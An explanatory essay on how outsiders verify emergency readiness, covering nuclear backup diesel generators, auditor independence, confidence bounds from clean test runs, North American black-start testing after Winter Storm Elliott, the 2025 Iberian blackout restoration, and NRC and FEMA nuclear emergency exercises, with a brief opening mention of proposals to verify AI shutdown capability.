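# Independent verification of emergency readiness, from power grids to AI shutdown

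## What it takes to verify that someone is ready

Independent verification of emergency readiness means having someone outside an organisation check whether it could do what it has promised to do in an emergency. Regulators watch nuclear plants rehearse for accidents, supervisors ask banks for proof that they could restore their systems, and lawmakers have begun to propose that AI developers show they could shut a model down. Because emergencies are rare, the capacity to respond is seldom used and can decay without anyone noticing.

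A verifier checks a readiness claim, a statement that an organisation could carry out a named emergency action within a stated time and under stated conditions. American nuclear power plants make one about their emergency diesel generators. If a plant loses grid power, each generator must start, connect to the bus (the conductor that feeds the plant's safety equipment) and carry the load until normal power returns. *Enhanced Component Performance Study* (Ma, 2023), a review of these generators for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, generally counted a start as a failure if it took more than 20 seconds, a limit anyone could check with a stopwatch.

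A plant can have a good plan and a valid certificate even if its generator does not work. The plan is the written procedure for a loss of power. The certificate is an inspector's signed statement that the generator met certain criteria as of the day of signing. The capability is whether the generator would start tonight, with the fuel now in the tank and the people now on shift.

Organisations that take planning seriously can still lack the capability their plans describe. The US Department of Energy has detailed emergency rules for its laboratories and plants that handle hazardous materials. Its inspector general found those rules "well defined" but the effort to put them fully into practice "less than adequate", the trade magazine Safety+Health reported in *Emergency preparedness problems still exist at DOE sites*. Some sites had not finished the required planning, and officials did not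 always resolve the problems they knew about.

### Kinds of evidence, from paper to the real thing

Document review is the weakest kind of evidence. An assessor who reads the plans may find a flaw that refutes a readiness claim, such as nobody on the night shift having the authority to act, but can't confirm the claim that way, because even a flawless procedure will fail if the engine it depends on has seized.

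Simulation comes next, either as a computer model or as a tabletop exercise in which staff talk through what they would do. It can cover scenarios too dangerous to stage and is good at exposing muddled decisions, but it includes only the failures its designers thought of.

In an announced test, people carry out the emergency action on a day they know about in advance. Success proves that the action is physically possible with those people and machines on that day. In an unannounced test, the people tested do not know the time in advance, and ideally do not know the scenario either. This adds evidence about whether the action would work on an ordinary day, with whoever is on shift and whatever equipment is not away for repair. However, a surprise test that goes wrong can interrupt the service it was meant to protect, which gives organisers a reason to keep such tests small.

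Performance in a real emergency ranks highest as evidence of readiness because the conditions are indisputably realistic. But each emergency tests only one scenario, so one success in a mild emergency can be weaker evidence than a dozen hard tests. A failure is also discovered too late to help the people who depended on the system.

Official assessments often mix these kinds, and their labels do not show which ones were used. The Department of Energy's *Emergency Management Program Review* (2019), which sets out how its outside assessors examine a site, lists document reviews, along with exercises and small performance tests that they may observe. A review may include "any or all" of the listed activities, so one site could pass after a live demonstration and another on its paperwork.

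Tests of the emergency diesel generators at nuclear plants have predicted their performance in real emergencies quite well. These generators allow an unusually good check because there are hundreds of them and they have been needed in real emergencies. Over 95% of the demands for them to start are tests, so Ma compared the industry's average failure rates with the record from genuine losses of voltage between 2003 and 2022. Ma excluded automatic starts in which the bus still had power, because the generator never had to carry the load. That left 597 real starts at 95 plants, or roughly one per plant every three years. The average rates predicted 1.3 failures to start, and none occurred. In the first hour of carrying load, there was 1 failure in 347 demands, against 1.1 expected. Over 5,346 further hours of running, there were 4 failures, against 6.3 expected.

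The evidence is less reassuring for standby generators outside nuclear plants. *Reliability of emergency and standby diesel generators*, a National Renewable Energy Laboratory analysis of stand-alone machines serving hospitals, military bases and commercial buildings, concluded that the commonly used reliability metrics are inadequate to predict performance during a grid outage. It proposed additional metrics, including the likelihood that the generator is available when the outage begins and that it then starts. The nuclear study keeps separate figures for being out of service, starting, taking up load and continuing to run. That is probably a large part of why its figures are reliable, since a single overall figure can look good even when one of the steps is weak.

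### Who does the checking

It also matters who produced the evidence. The cheapest arrangement is self-report, in which the organisation measures and submits its own result. This creates an obvious conflict of interest, but the organisation knows its own equipment best, and no outsider could collect as much data. Even the reassuring diesel figures are based on failure reports to a database run by the industry's own body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Ma's comparison starts in 2003 because real demands were reported inconsistently before then.

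The Department of Energy (2026) combines self-reports with outside checks. Each site writes an annual readiness plan, and headquarters compiles the data into a department-wide report. The September 2025 report drew on plans from fiscal years 2023 and 2024, so even the newest data were about a year old. An oversight office that does not run the sites also independently assesses their emergency programmes.

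An audit is an outsider's examination of records, plans and systems against stated criteria, with or without a live demonstration. Often the organisation under audit chooses and pays the auditor, who may lose next year's contract for reporting bad news. The best measurement of how this affects the accuracy of audits comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting plants had to file a yearly audit from a firm they hired themselves. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment there with all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. To learn the true emissions, they sent independent technicians to measure the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit.

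Under the ordinary system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit, and the false readings clustered just under it. An audit often sold for less than it cost to take the measurements, which suggests that some auditors never took them. The plant was the auditor's customer, and the strict written rules did not change that. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and an auditor caught cheating could lose its certification.

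For half of the plants, Duflo and colleagues instead assigned the auditors at random and paid them a flat fee from a central pool. Technicians re-measured a random fifth of the readings without notice, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended on their accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by 80%, and the plants then cut their emissions. Auditors who worked in both groups at once were more truthful under the new terms, so the result does not come from picking more honest people. Because the reforms were introduced together, the experiment doesn't show which of them mattered most. It also tested pollution audits in one Indian state, which are very different from emergency drills. Still, the incentive behind the false reports is present wherever the client picks the examiner.

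A regulator who observes a test does not depend on the organisation for business and can usually compel access. This makes it a witnessed test, in which the organisation demonstrates the emergency action in front of someone who does not work for it. The regulator can also issue a finding, a formally recorded deficiency that the organisation must correct. But regulators have interests too. One that approved a plant last year has a reason to avoid discovering that the approval was a mistake. In the extreme case, the regulator serves the industry it oversees. This is called regulatory capture, and it comes up again with Fukushima Daiichi.

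Peer reviewers come from organisations that do the same work, so they know where the weak spots tend to be. They also know that their own organisation will be reviewed before long, perhaps by the people they are reviewing now, which gives them a reason to be lenient. A whole profession may also miss the same problem, and then a visiting colleague will miss it too.

Independence does not make up for weak evidence. A careful regulator who has only read the emergency plan knows less about whether a backup generator will start than a mechanic who started it that morning.

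### What a run of clean tests proves

Suppose a capability has passed every test so far. How confident should anyone be about the next time? If the probability of failure on each occasion is p, and the occasions are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, and so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

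If all n tests succeed, the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of failure is roughly 3/n for large n, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. After one successful test the bound is 95%, so a single success rules out only a capability that nearly always fails. Ten successes lower the bound to 26%, 59 lower it to 5%, and 299 lower it to 1%. The true failure probability may be far below the bound, but the tests have not shown that it is.

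*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the formula for small medical trials in which no patient has had a particular side effect. It warns against concluding from such a trial that the treatment is harmless, and also uses the formula to decide how many patients a trial needs. For example, up to 31% of patients on a certain dose of the cancer drug cisplatin permanently lose some hearing. If seven patients take it with a protective treatment and none loses hearing, one can infer with 90% confidence that the rate with that treatment is below 31%. *Standard Practice for Setting an Upper Confidence Bound for a Fraction* (2009), from the standards body ASTM, gives a procedure for the same problem in industry, when inspectors find no defective items in a sample.

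One failure in ten tests raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 39%, from 26% with no failures. An organisation that repeats a failed test and reports only the successful repeat has therefore discarded information, even if it fixed the fault.

The diesels show how much data a strong claim needs. In twenty years of emergencies at 95 plants, the generators had no failures in 597 real starts. That gives 95% confidence that they fail to start at most 0.5% of the time, compared with the roughly 0.2% implied by the industry-average rate. Even this record doesn't support a much stronger claim, and most organisations have only a handful of tests.

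### How long a dead device stays hidden

A standby device can also fail between tests, and because nobody is using it, the failure goes unnoticed until the next test or emergency. If such failures occur at a constant rate of λ per year, and someone tests the device every T years and repairs any fault, the chance of a failure within one interval is about λT. The failure is equally likely to come early or late in the interval, so on average the device stays broken for half of it. Its average unavailability, the fraction of time it would not work, is therefore about λT/2.

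In *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of university slides on safety systems, Lundteigen and Rausand reach the same result by averaging the probability of a hidden failure over the interval. This average can be read as the share of time the device is in a failed state, or as the chance that it is in that state when an emergency occurs at a random moment.

For example, a device that fails silently once in ten years on average has a failure rate λ of 0.1 per year. If it is tested every three years, its average unavailability is 0.1 × 3 / 2, or 15%. Testing the same device every year reduces that to 5%, a cut of about two thirds. (The exact figures are 13.6% and 4.8%, since λT/2 is an approximation for small values of λT.) The risk also rises between tests. With a three-year interval, the chance that the device is dead grows from almost zero just after a successful test to 26% just before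 the next one.

Tests have drawbacks that the formula leaves out. According to teaching material from MIT OpenCourseWare, a test can cause a failure or introduce a defect that surfaces later, and staff can test the wrong component or reconnect the right one incorrectly. The device may also be out of service during the test and any repair. For some equipment, testing beyond a certain frequency does more harm than good.

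### When the arithmetic misleads

Both formulas depend on representativeness, which is how closely test conditions match those of a real emergency. Suppose the annual test of the device above can reveal only 80% of its possible failures because it never runs the device at full load. The other 20% go undetected and accumulate. Even if every annual test takes place on schedule, the average unavailability over ten years without a full-load run is about 14%, nearly three times what the formula gives for annual tests.

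Advance notice is a common reason that tests are unrepresentative. The organisation can fill the tank, bring in its best crew and rehearse the script. These preparations are legitimate, but there would be no time for them in a real emergency. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) measured this kind of effect in American air quality. Under the federal Clean Air Act, some monitors take readings once every six days on a public schedule. Satellite data for the same areas showed significantly dirtier air on the days without monitoring. The gap came from short-term cuts in pollution on monitored days, especially when a city was at high risk of breaking the standard. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped to coordinate the cuts.

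Evidence from hospitals points the other way. *Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017) reports a Danish trial that randomly assigned 23 hospitals to accreditation visits with or without warning. It found no differences in how well the two groups met the performance indicators, though a trial this small could easily have missed a modest effect. The two results may also be compatible, because a factory can cut its emissions for a day, whereas a hospital can hardly rebuild its routines in the weeks before a visit. If so, notice distorts a test most where readiness is easy to stage, and staffing and rehearsal for an emergency drill seem closer to the factory's case than the hospital's. Fifty-nine announced tests without a failure would then put a 5% upper bound on the chance that a prepared crew fails, but no bound on the chance that an unprepared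 crew does.

The other assumption is that the tests are independent. Pooling similar devices gives a longer record, but the average can hide a bad group. In Ma's data, seven of the nuclear diesels, from two manufacturers, had 63 failures in total, while the industry average would have predicted about 21. Ten starts of one generator on one warm afternoon are not ten independent tests either, because whatever made the first start easy also helped the other nine.

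This mistake matters most for backup systems, because people install several on the assumption that they will not all fail at once. In a common-cause failure, one cause disables several supposedly separate systems. It might be a cold spell, a faulty batch of parts or the same error in every maintenance manual. Lundteigen and Rausand give an example with three identical devices, any two of which are enough. Each fails about once in 114 years, and the failure stays hidden until a yearly test. If all failures were independent, the system would be unavailable less than 0.01% of the time. If a tenth of each device's failures instead came from a cause that disables all three together, unavailability would rise more than sixfold, and the shared cause would account for about 87% of it. Adding a fourth device would barely help, because the same cause would disable it too.

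Separate tests can miss a shared cause of failure if it is absent when they are run. Testing all the devices at the same time is better, since an emergency requires them all at once, but the shared cause still has to be present for the test to reveal it. Two black-start units, generators that can restart a dead grid without outside power, could pass every test in a mild spring and fail together in the first hard frost.

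## Black-start tests on the North American power grid

Most large power stations need electricity to start. Their pumps, fans and control systems normally take it from the grid, so after a total blackout they need another source. Grid operators therefore designate some generators as black-start units, which can start on their own and then help the others start. Operators claim that these units could restore the whole system. Regulators won't black out a region to test that claim, so they rely on tests of single units and on computer models of the rest.

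### How a dead grid restarts

A black start begins at one power station. A hydroelectric plant needs very little electricity to open its gates and let water turn the turbine. A gas turbine needs more help, because something has to spin it before it can run on its own fuel. Some of the plants surveyed for NERC's *Blackstart Resource Availability and Readiness in the Eastern and Western Interconnections* (2025) keep a diesel generator on site to begin the process. (NERC is the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes the reliability standards for the continent's high-voltage grid.)

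Once the first unit is running, operators use it to energise a cranking path, a stretch of the transmission network isolated from the rest, which leads to a second, usually larger, power station. That station can then start its pumps and fans, and its output lets operators extend the live network further.

Operators also have to reconnect some customers early, and not necessarily the most important ones. Generation and consumption must match from moment to moment. If consumption is too low, the generators speed up and the frequency rises, while lightly loaded lines push up the voltage. If too many customers are reconnected at once, the generators slow down and may disconnect to protect themselves. This risk grows with the length of the outage, because the heaters and refrigerators on a circuit that has been without power for hours all start drawing power at once.

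An electrical island is a group of generators and customers that run together, cut off from the wider network. Operators usually build several islands at the same time, match their frequencies and voltages, then join them. If a neighbouring grid still has power, they can also restore power inwards from the border, which is easier because the neighbour's generators hold the frequency steady.

### What the standard demands

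NERC's standards become binding in the United States once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. FERC's *System Restoration Reliability Standards* (2011) approved an earlier version of the black-start standard. The current version, NERC's *System Restoration from Blackstart Resources* (EOP-005-3), requires every transmission operator, the company responsible for the high-voltage network in its area, to have a restoration plan. A reliability coordinator, the body with the highest authority over grid operation across a wider region, must approve the plan.

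An outsider therefore examines the plan, but only on paper. The transmission operator must also verify at least once every five years that the plan would work, by analysing real events, simulation or testing. NERC's *System Restoration from Blackstart Resources* (2016), a draft of the current version, requires the operator to show that the black-start units can supply the power and voltage support that the cranking paths need, and that there is enough load in the right places, and enough generation, to keep voltage and frequency within limits. Simulation is the obvious choice because large blackouts are rare and a live test of a whole path could disturb customers. The draft's example of suitable evidence is the output of a power-flow model.

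A live test is compulsory only for the black-start units themselves, at least once every three calendar years. According to the draft, the test must show two things:

- The unit can start while isolated, with no support from the grid. Some units are designed to keep running through a blackout instead, and these must show that they can stay energised without a connection to the rest of the system.
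- The unit can energise the bus through which it would feed the network.

If the tester cannot energise a bus during the test, they may confirm the capability indirectly, for example by checking that the relay that closes the circuit breaker would operate. The transmission operator decides how long each test must last, and the draft sets no minimum.

A unit can therefore pass the test on a mild day in May while burning gas from a pipeline whose compressors run on grid electricity. It does not have to send power down the cranking path, start the next power station, supply any customers or use its backup fuel, if it has any.

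The tests are also infrequent, and an owner who tests at the minimum rate gets about three results in nine years. Even if all three starts succeed, the formula for clean runs gives a 95% upper bound of 63% on the chance that the next start fails. The rule counts calendar years, so tests in January 2022 and December 2025 could both be on time, and a fault that appeared soon after the first test might stay hidden for almost four years.

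### Who sees the test

The company that operates the generator runs the test and records the results. Under the 2016 draft, the record must name the unit and give the date, the length of the test, the time the unit took to start and any requirement it did not meet. The company must provide the results within 30 days if the transmission operator or reliability coordinator asks for them. NERC, or one of the six regional organisations that enforce its standards, can then check compliance.

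That check is mostly an audit of records. For each requirement, the draft lists the evidence a company should hold, such as a dated plan with the coordinator's approval, training materials, operator logs or e-mails with receipts. For the black-start test, the evidence is dated documentation of the results. An auditor can use it to catch a company that skipped a test or ran it late, but would find it much harder to tell whether the crew had spent the previous week getting the machine ready.

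The draft does not require a witness. NERC found in 2025 that some organisations add this requirement themselves, and some reliability coordinators have begun to invite system operators (the control-room staff who run the grid) to occasional tests. The stated reason was training, but operators would also make good witnesses, because they would depend on the unit in a blackout and so gain nothing from a false pass. Their independence is weaker where one utility owns both the power station and the network, because the witness and the tester then have the same employer.

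### What Winter Storm Elliott did to black-start units

Winter Storm Elliott struck the eastern United States between 21 and 26 December 2022. At the worst point, more than 127,000 MW of generation was unavailable in the Eastern Interconnection, the synchronised grid that serves most of the eastern half of the country. This was 18% of the resources planners had expected to have. Operators cut off more than 5,400 MW of demand to keep the system stable, the largest controlled cut in that grid's history. The grid did not collapse, so operators did not need to black-start it.

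If the grid had collapsed during the storm, many of the generators meant to restart it would have had problems. The official inquiry counted 155 designated black-start units that broke down, lost part of their output or failed to start. They had a combined capacity of about 19,000 MW, and 119 of them burned natural gas.

The 155 can't be turned into a failure rate for black starts because NERC gives no total for the designated units that could have failed. The outages also occurred over six days, and some may have been short or partial, so the 19,000 MW was not necessarily all unavailable at once.

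The storm was still easier on these units than a real black start in one important way, because the grid could power the electric heating that keeps a plant's pipes and instruments from freezing. In a blackout, a unit might sit idle in the cold without that heating before anyone tried to start it. Units that broke down during the storm would therefore be unlikely to do better in a blackout in similar cold.

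Winter Storm Elliott also affected more than 150 units within a week. Units are tested one at a time, on dates spread over three years, so the test records would not reveal a common-cause failure of this kind.

### What the follow-up studies found

Winter Storm Uri caused widespread outages in February 2021 on the Texas grid, which is largely separate from the grids in the rest of the country. In December 2023, federal, NERC and regional staff published a study of the state's black-start units. They recommended that the bodies responsible for restoration plans examine each unit for single points of failure, such as a shared fuel source, and consider storing gas away from the plant. They also called for mandatory tests to show that units with two fuels can start entirely on the second one. Such a test would reproduce a blackout in which the main fuel has run out and no outside electricity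 is available.

After Winter Storm Elliott, NERC and its regional organisations began a similar study of the Eastern and Western Interconnections in August 2024, and federal staff took part. They surveyed the 11 US reliability coordinators in those grids, along with selected transmission companies and owners of gas-fired black-start units, and also approached three gas industry organisations. The questions covered fuel contracts, maintenance, testing, training and communication.

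The study team did not run any tests, so the results are self-reported. Participants were probably more candid because the team promised them confidentiality and the study was not an enforcement exercise. Companies have little reason to invent weaknesses, so the gaps they admitted are probably real, but their statements about their strengths deserve more caution.

Fuel was the largest gap. Only three of the 11 reliability coordinators had criteria for how much backup fuel a unit must have and how long it must be able to run, which ranged from 12 to 16 hours. Most coordinators just monitored fuel levels through surveys. Of the 79 organisations that answered a question about their main fuel, 42% had no firm contract for the supply of gas, its transport or both. In a shortage, the pipeline company serves customers with firm contracts first.

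Several participants assumed that gas would keep flowing in the first stages of a restoration, but the study team knew of no analysis to support this. Some of the compressor stations that push gas through the pipelines need electricity from the grid, so a black-start unit could need gas that cannot reach it until the unit has restored power to those stations. The risk varies a lot from place to place. One gas company reported that 97% of the compressor stations on its main lines run on gas and have backup generators.

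A second fuel, usually oil, is supposed to let a unit start when gas is unavailable. About half of the units surveyed could use one, but only a few of those reported testing a start on it. Most ran their black-start tests on the main fuel. At least one unit has to start on gas before it can switch to its other fuel, so the second fuel would not help it start if the gas had already stopped. Most participants had not looked into how a blackout would affect their oil supplier's ability to refill the tank, and they usually contacted that supplier by e-mail or landline.

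Cold-weather plans were mostly separate from black-start plans. Plants trained for winter and for black starts, but seldom for both at once. There was no sign that the simulator exercises for control-room staff included extreme cold. The restoration plans also lacked clear criteria for how long a unit could sit idle below freezing before it needed extra protection. One participant argued that the weather should not matter because the plant's freeze plan would already be in operation, but after Winter Storm Elliott that is hard to accept without a test.

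The study made nine recommendations, mostly in cautious language. It recommended that bodies responsible for restoration "consider" periodically testing whether dual-fuel units can start on their second fuel, perhaps every year or before each winter, and look for chances to run these tests in extreme cold where possible. It also recommended that they consider testing and timing the switch from one fuel to the other. The study team endorsed the earlier Texas study's recommendation for a testing requirement but worded its own more softly. The team acknowledged that tests on a second fuel can be costly or run into environmental limits.

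The study accepts a tabletop exercise if a winter test is not practical, though the exercise can't reveal a frozen valve.

### Tests without a date

All of these proposals leave open whether the owner should know the date of the test. The inquiry into Elliott asked the later study to evaluate whether "unscheduled, unannounced, or criteria-based testing" would improve reliability in extreme cold. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the Texas grid, uses this kind of testing. None of the nine recommendations addresses this question.

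Advance notice matters because it makes a black-start test easy to prepare for. Even a surprise start on a January morning would not closely reproduce a blackout if the test ended when the unit energised its bus. It would also cost money because the generator would have to stop its normal work at short notice. One compromise would be to keep the scheduled tests and add surprise starts for a random sample of units each winter, much as the reformed audits in Gujarat re-measured a random fifth of the readings.

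### The Iberian restoration of April 2025

Spain and Portugal had to carry out the full black-start procedure after their grids collapsed at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. The European Network of Transmission System Operators for Electricity (ENTSO-E), the association of Europe's high-voltage grid operators, set up a panel to investigate. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, the panel had 49 members from grid operators, regional coordination centres and regulators. Its two leaders came from the Austrian and Hungarian operators, which the blackout had not affected, but the panel also included Spanish and Portuguese experts.

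Portugal had two plants with black-start capability, Castelo do Bode and Tapada do Outeiro. The grid operator requested black starts from them at 12:35 and 12:43, the trade magazine PAC World reported. Both plants failed at first. They succeeded at 16:11 and 17:26, according to ENTSO-E (2025), so the country waited about three and a half hours for its first island and almost five for its second.

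Spain's black starts also had mixed results. Several hydroelectric plants began theirs within the first hour, and eight islands were running by 15:30, according to Power Peak Digest, another trade publication. But Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, citing the panel's final report, says that attempts to build up the grid from local power stations failed in several places, including Galicia, Cantabria, Toledo and Andalusia. Operators had to re-energise those regions from their neighbours.

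The panel's explanation includes trouble starting black-start units, which *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*, from the German technology site heise online, also highlights. Other problems arose after the units had started. Operators struggled to keep islands stable because they could not control some of the renewable generation inside them, and they often could not see what small generators such as rooftop solar were doing. Voice communication failed at power stations and local network companies, although the high-voltage grid operators' own systems kept working. A test that ended at the power station's bus would not have revealed any of these later problems.

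The weather was mild and sunny, so cold can't explain the failed starts. Without the plants' earlier test records, we also can't tell how well those records predicted the result. At most, the day shows that official black-start status doesn't guarantee that a plant will start on the first attempt.

The restoration ultimately succeeded. Portugal's transmission grid was fully back at 00:22 and Spain's at about 04:00. By 07:00 Spain had restored 99.95% of demand, according to its grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025). A line from France was live again at 12:44, 11 minutes after the collapse, and one from Morocco followed at 13:04. Because power could come in across the borders, a failed black start in one region delayed restoration but did not prevent it.

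American operators may not be able to count on power from neighbouring systems. NERC found that their restoration plans generally leave it out, although several organisations would consider using it if it were available. In a cold spell as widespread as Winter Storm Elliott, the neighbours might have none to spare. Substations also need batteries to operate their switches during a blackout, and most of the batteries in the American survey were designed to last eight hours. Parts of Spain were without power for as long as 16 hours. Operators would reach many substations well before then, and some have portable generators, but a slow restoration could leave others without the power to reconnect.

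The panel's final report, published in March 2026, recommends mandatory, realistic tests of black starts and island operation every three years. According to Power Magazine, the tests should cover different generator modes and particular kinds of load, such as hydroelectric pumps or batteries. The trade site Digital Substation adds that a test should also follow any significant change to a plant's voltage regulator or protection systems. North America already tests its black-start units every three years. Under the European proposal, a plant would also have to show that it can sustain an island, the stage at which several of the Iberian attempts ran into difficulty. The panel also recommends joint restoration exercises at least every three years and voice links that work for 24 hours without public networks. Its recommendations are voluntary, and it has no mandate to check whether anyone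 follows them.

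## Nuclear emergency exercises watched by United States regulators

Every American nuclear power plant must rehearse a serious accident in front of federal evaluators every two years, whereas no outsider has to watch a black-start test. The nuclear requirement dates from the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, when part of a reactor core melted and officials struggled to decide who should evacuate.

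That December, President Carter gave the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) the lead federal role in planning for the area outside a plant's fence. FEMA's *Publication of Radiological Emergency Preparedness (REP) Program Strategic Review Draft Final Recommendations* (1998) describes how FEMA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) divide the work. Under its REP programme, FEMA reviews the plans of state and local governments, evaluates their exercises and reports its conclusions to the NRC. The NRC, which licenses the plants, judges the plant's own staff and uses both judgements to decide whether the plant may operate.

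FEMA cannot penalise a county that performs badly. The NRC can instead penalise the company that holds the licence, even though that company does not control the county's police or school buses.

### One exercise from start to finish

The company that runs the plant writes the scenario, and the NRC and FEMA review it. The date is public well in advance. Exelon Nuclear's *2003 Emergency Preparedness Exercise Objectives* (2003) gave the NRC the company's aims for an exercise at the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania 90 days before it was due to take place on Tuesday 18 November. In 2025, HSToday's *FEMA to Assess Pennsylvania's Emergency Response Readiness in Nuclear Exercise* announced another exercise at Limerick, also for Tuesday 18 November. An "extent-of-play" agreement settles beforehand which organisations and facilities will take part and what they will demonstrate.

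Participants are not supposed to know the scenario in advance. It usually begins with a modest fault and gets worse, and plant staff must recognise which of four emergency classes it has reached. From least to most serious, these are Unusual Event, Alert, Site Area Emergency and General Emergency. In a General Emergency, severe core damage is under way or imminent and people outside the site may need protection. Once staff declare an emergency, they have 15 minutes to notify state and local authorities. They also estimate the radiation doses that people nearby could receive and recommend protective actions, such as evacuating or staying indoors.

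The NRC's *Exercise Evaluation* (2026), the procedure its inspectors follow, allots 80 to 85 hours for each inspection. Inspectors focus on how staff classify the emergency, notify the authorities, estimate doses and recommend protective measures. They time how long the plant's emergency centres take to become ready after an emergency is declared. They also watch for prompting, because a hint from an exercise controller could hide a mistake a player was about to make.

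The inspectors keep any weaknesses they notice to themselves until the plant's staff have held their own critique and presented the conclusions to senior management. If the staff overlooked or misjudged a weakness, the inspectors can make the failure of the critique a finding in its own right. The exercise therefore also tests whether the staff can recognise their own mistakes, which matters because the company scores most of its drills itself.

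The NRC may require a remedial exercise if the first one was a poor test, for example because the same people had recently practised much of the same scenario. Inspectors should not assume that an old weakness is gone just because "one well-drilled team" succeeded once.

Some parts of an exercise are still far from realistic. In an armed-attack scenario, participants may talk through some actions or perform them out of order, and they may set up the command post in advance. If the plant and the local responders do their parts on different days, plant employees can play the county officials over the telephone.

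### How FEMA scores the responders

FEMA's evaluators watch state and local organisations in the emergency planning zone, which extends about ten miles from the plant. They might follow officials deciding whether to evacuate, a team measuring radiation in a field or staff checking evacuees for contamination. FEMA's *Radiological Emergency Preparedness* (2001) replaced a list of 34 objectives with six evaluation areas, so that evaluators could judge results more than individual steps. For example, responders must demonstrate a main communications system and at least one backup. If one fails, FEMA records a problem only if the failure harmed the response or could have done so.

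FEMA now classifies the failures it records by their consequences. A Level 1 finding is a failure serious enough to cast doubt on whether responders could protect the public, and they must correct it within 120 days, often by repeating the action in front of an evaluator. A Level 2 finding is a failure that would not by itself endanger the public, and the organisation generally has until the next biennial exercise to correct it. Telling the wrong towns to evacuate could be a Level 1 finding, while a paperwork error at a reception centre would more likely be Level 2.

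To keep its licence, a plant must give the NRC "reasonable assurance" that adequate protective measures "can and will be taken" in a radiological emergency. For the area outside the plant, FEMA first checks the written plans against 16 planning standards, then relies mainly on the exercise to judge whether responders could carry them out. If the NRC finds that reasonable assurance is missing and nobody corrects the problem within four months, it must decide whether to shut the reactor down or take other action.

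Reasonable assurance has no numerical value. If each exercise counted as one independent test, and a site passed all four of its exercises in eight years, the 95% upper confidence bound on its chance of failing the next would be 53%. This calculation understates the evidence, because each exercise contains dozens of separate tasks. But it also assumes that an exercise is as hard as a real accident, even though sites get months of notice before an exercise.

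The exercises are particularly weak evidence of readiness on nights and weekends. In 2001 FEMA stopped requiring responders to demonstrate a shift change every six years. Instead, they would certify in an annual letter that they had enough staff, and FEMA would review this during visits. FEMA had also asked whether to rotate exercises among shifts or start some outside working hours. Emergency managers overwhelmingly opposed both ideas, arguing that many responders were volunteers who already had too many exercises. Some wanted FEMA to grade only their primary team. The NRC's staff supported off-hours and unannounced exercises because real accidents also happen at inconvenient times. FEMA agreed in principle but postponed setting a standard.

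A committee of FEMA and NRC officials had proposed a more demanding test in 1998. Once every six years, a FEMA controller would start a drill without notice, and responders would have to show that they could alert the public within 15 minutes.

### The scores that plants report themselves

Between inspections, the NRC relies on performance indicators that the companies calculate and submit. The NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) explains the three that cover emergency preparedness. A plant in the Green band deals with its own problems under routine inspection. A plant in the White band gets more attention from the NRC, and one in the Yellow band gets more still.

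| Indicator | What the company reports | White | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drill and exercise performance | Share of classifications, notifications and protective recommendations that were accurate and on time | Below 90% | Below 70% |
| Drill participation | Share of key emergency staff who have taken part in drills | Below 80% | Below 60% |
| Facility and equipment readiness | Losses of an important emergency function lasting over 168 hours with no substitute in place | 1 or more in a quarter | 3 or more in a quarter |

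There is no Red band for these indicators, because the NRC decided that it should identify failures that serious by inspection.

The 90% threshold has a weak statistical basis. NRC staff reviewed exercise inspection reports from 1994 to 1997, counting an opportunity as a success if the inspectors had reported no problem. They estimated that plants had failed 51 of about 1,410 opportunities, a success rate of 96%. They then subtracted a standard deviation of 9.7 percentage points and rounded the result up from 87% to 90%. The NRC acknowledged that this calculation was not rigorous.

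The usual binomial formula gives a much smaller standard deviation. The NRC expected a plant to have about 120 opportunities over the two years the indicator covers. At the average success rate, the standard deviation would be √(0.964 × 0.036 / 120), or about 1.7 points. The Green band is therefore much wider than it needs to be to allow for chance. A plant whose staff failed 8% of the time, more than twice the average rate, would still usually be rated Green.

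Companies can also improve a poor score by holding more drills. Eight failures in 60 opportunities give a success rate of 87%, rated White, but eight in 120 give 93%, rated Green. Some NRC staff worried that this would make the indicator less meaningful. The agency eventually decided that it was an advantage because extra practice makes staff more proficient, which is a good reason to hold more drills but a weaker reason to trust the score.

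The participation indicator guards against a company raising its score by coaching one small team through numerous "dress rehearsals" and then counting only that team's final performance. The NRC set a generous threshold, partly because no rule required individual staff to take part in drills. Some of its inspectors thought the threshold was too generous to be useful.

The third indicator replaced one that measured the share of warning sirens that worked in scheduled tests. The NRC retired the siren indicator because it expected local authorities to switch to a national system that sends alerts without fixed sirens. The siren figures had not always been reliable. In its *Performance Indicators Clarifying Notes*, the NRC marked the data from Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, as discrepant, and it began an inspection.

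Inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) attend the biennial exercise and check the company's score for it. For most of the other drills that count toward the indicator, the NRC relies on the company's own critique, and the company's staff have probably prepared less for those drills than for the biennial exercise.

### Shoreham, where the county refused

The programme relies on local governments taking part. Suffolk County in New York refused to do so for Shoreham, a reactor that the Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) was building there. The county decided in 1983 that no plan could protect its residents in a serious accident, and Governor Mario Cuomo supported the county. LILCO responded by writing its own plan, in which company employees would direct traffic and help run an evacuation.

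The NRC had tried to keep exercise results out of its licensing hearings, but in 1984 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency could not exclude evidence so relevant to its decision. Opponents of a plant could then use an exercise to argue that the plant's emergency plan had a fundamental flaw.

FEMA evaluated LILCO's exercise in February 1986, with federal employees standing in for the missing officials. FEMA's regional director, Frank Petrone, resigned two months later after headquarters told him to remove from the report a statement that there could be no reasonable assurance unless state and local governments participated. NRC licensing boards later ruled that the exercise had been too limited to meet regulatory requirements and had exposed fundamental flaws in LILCO's plan.

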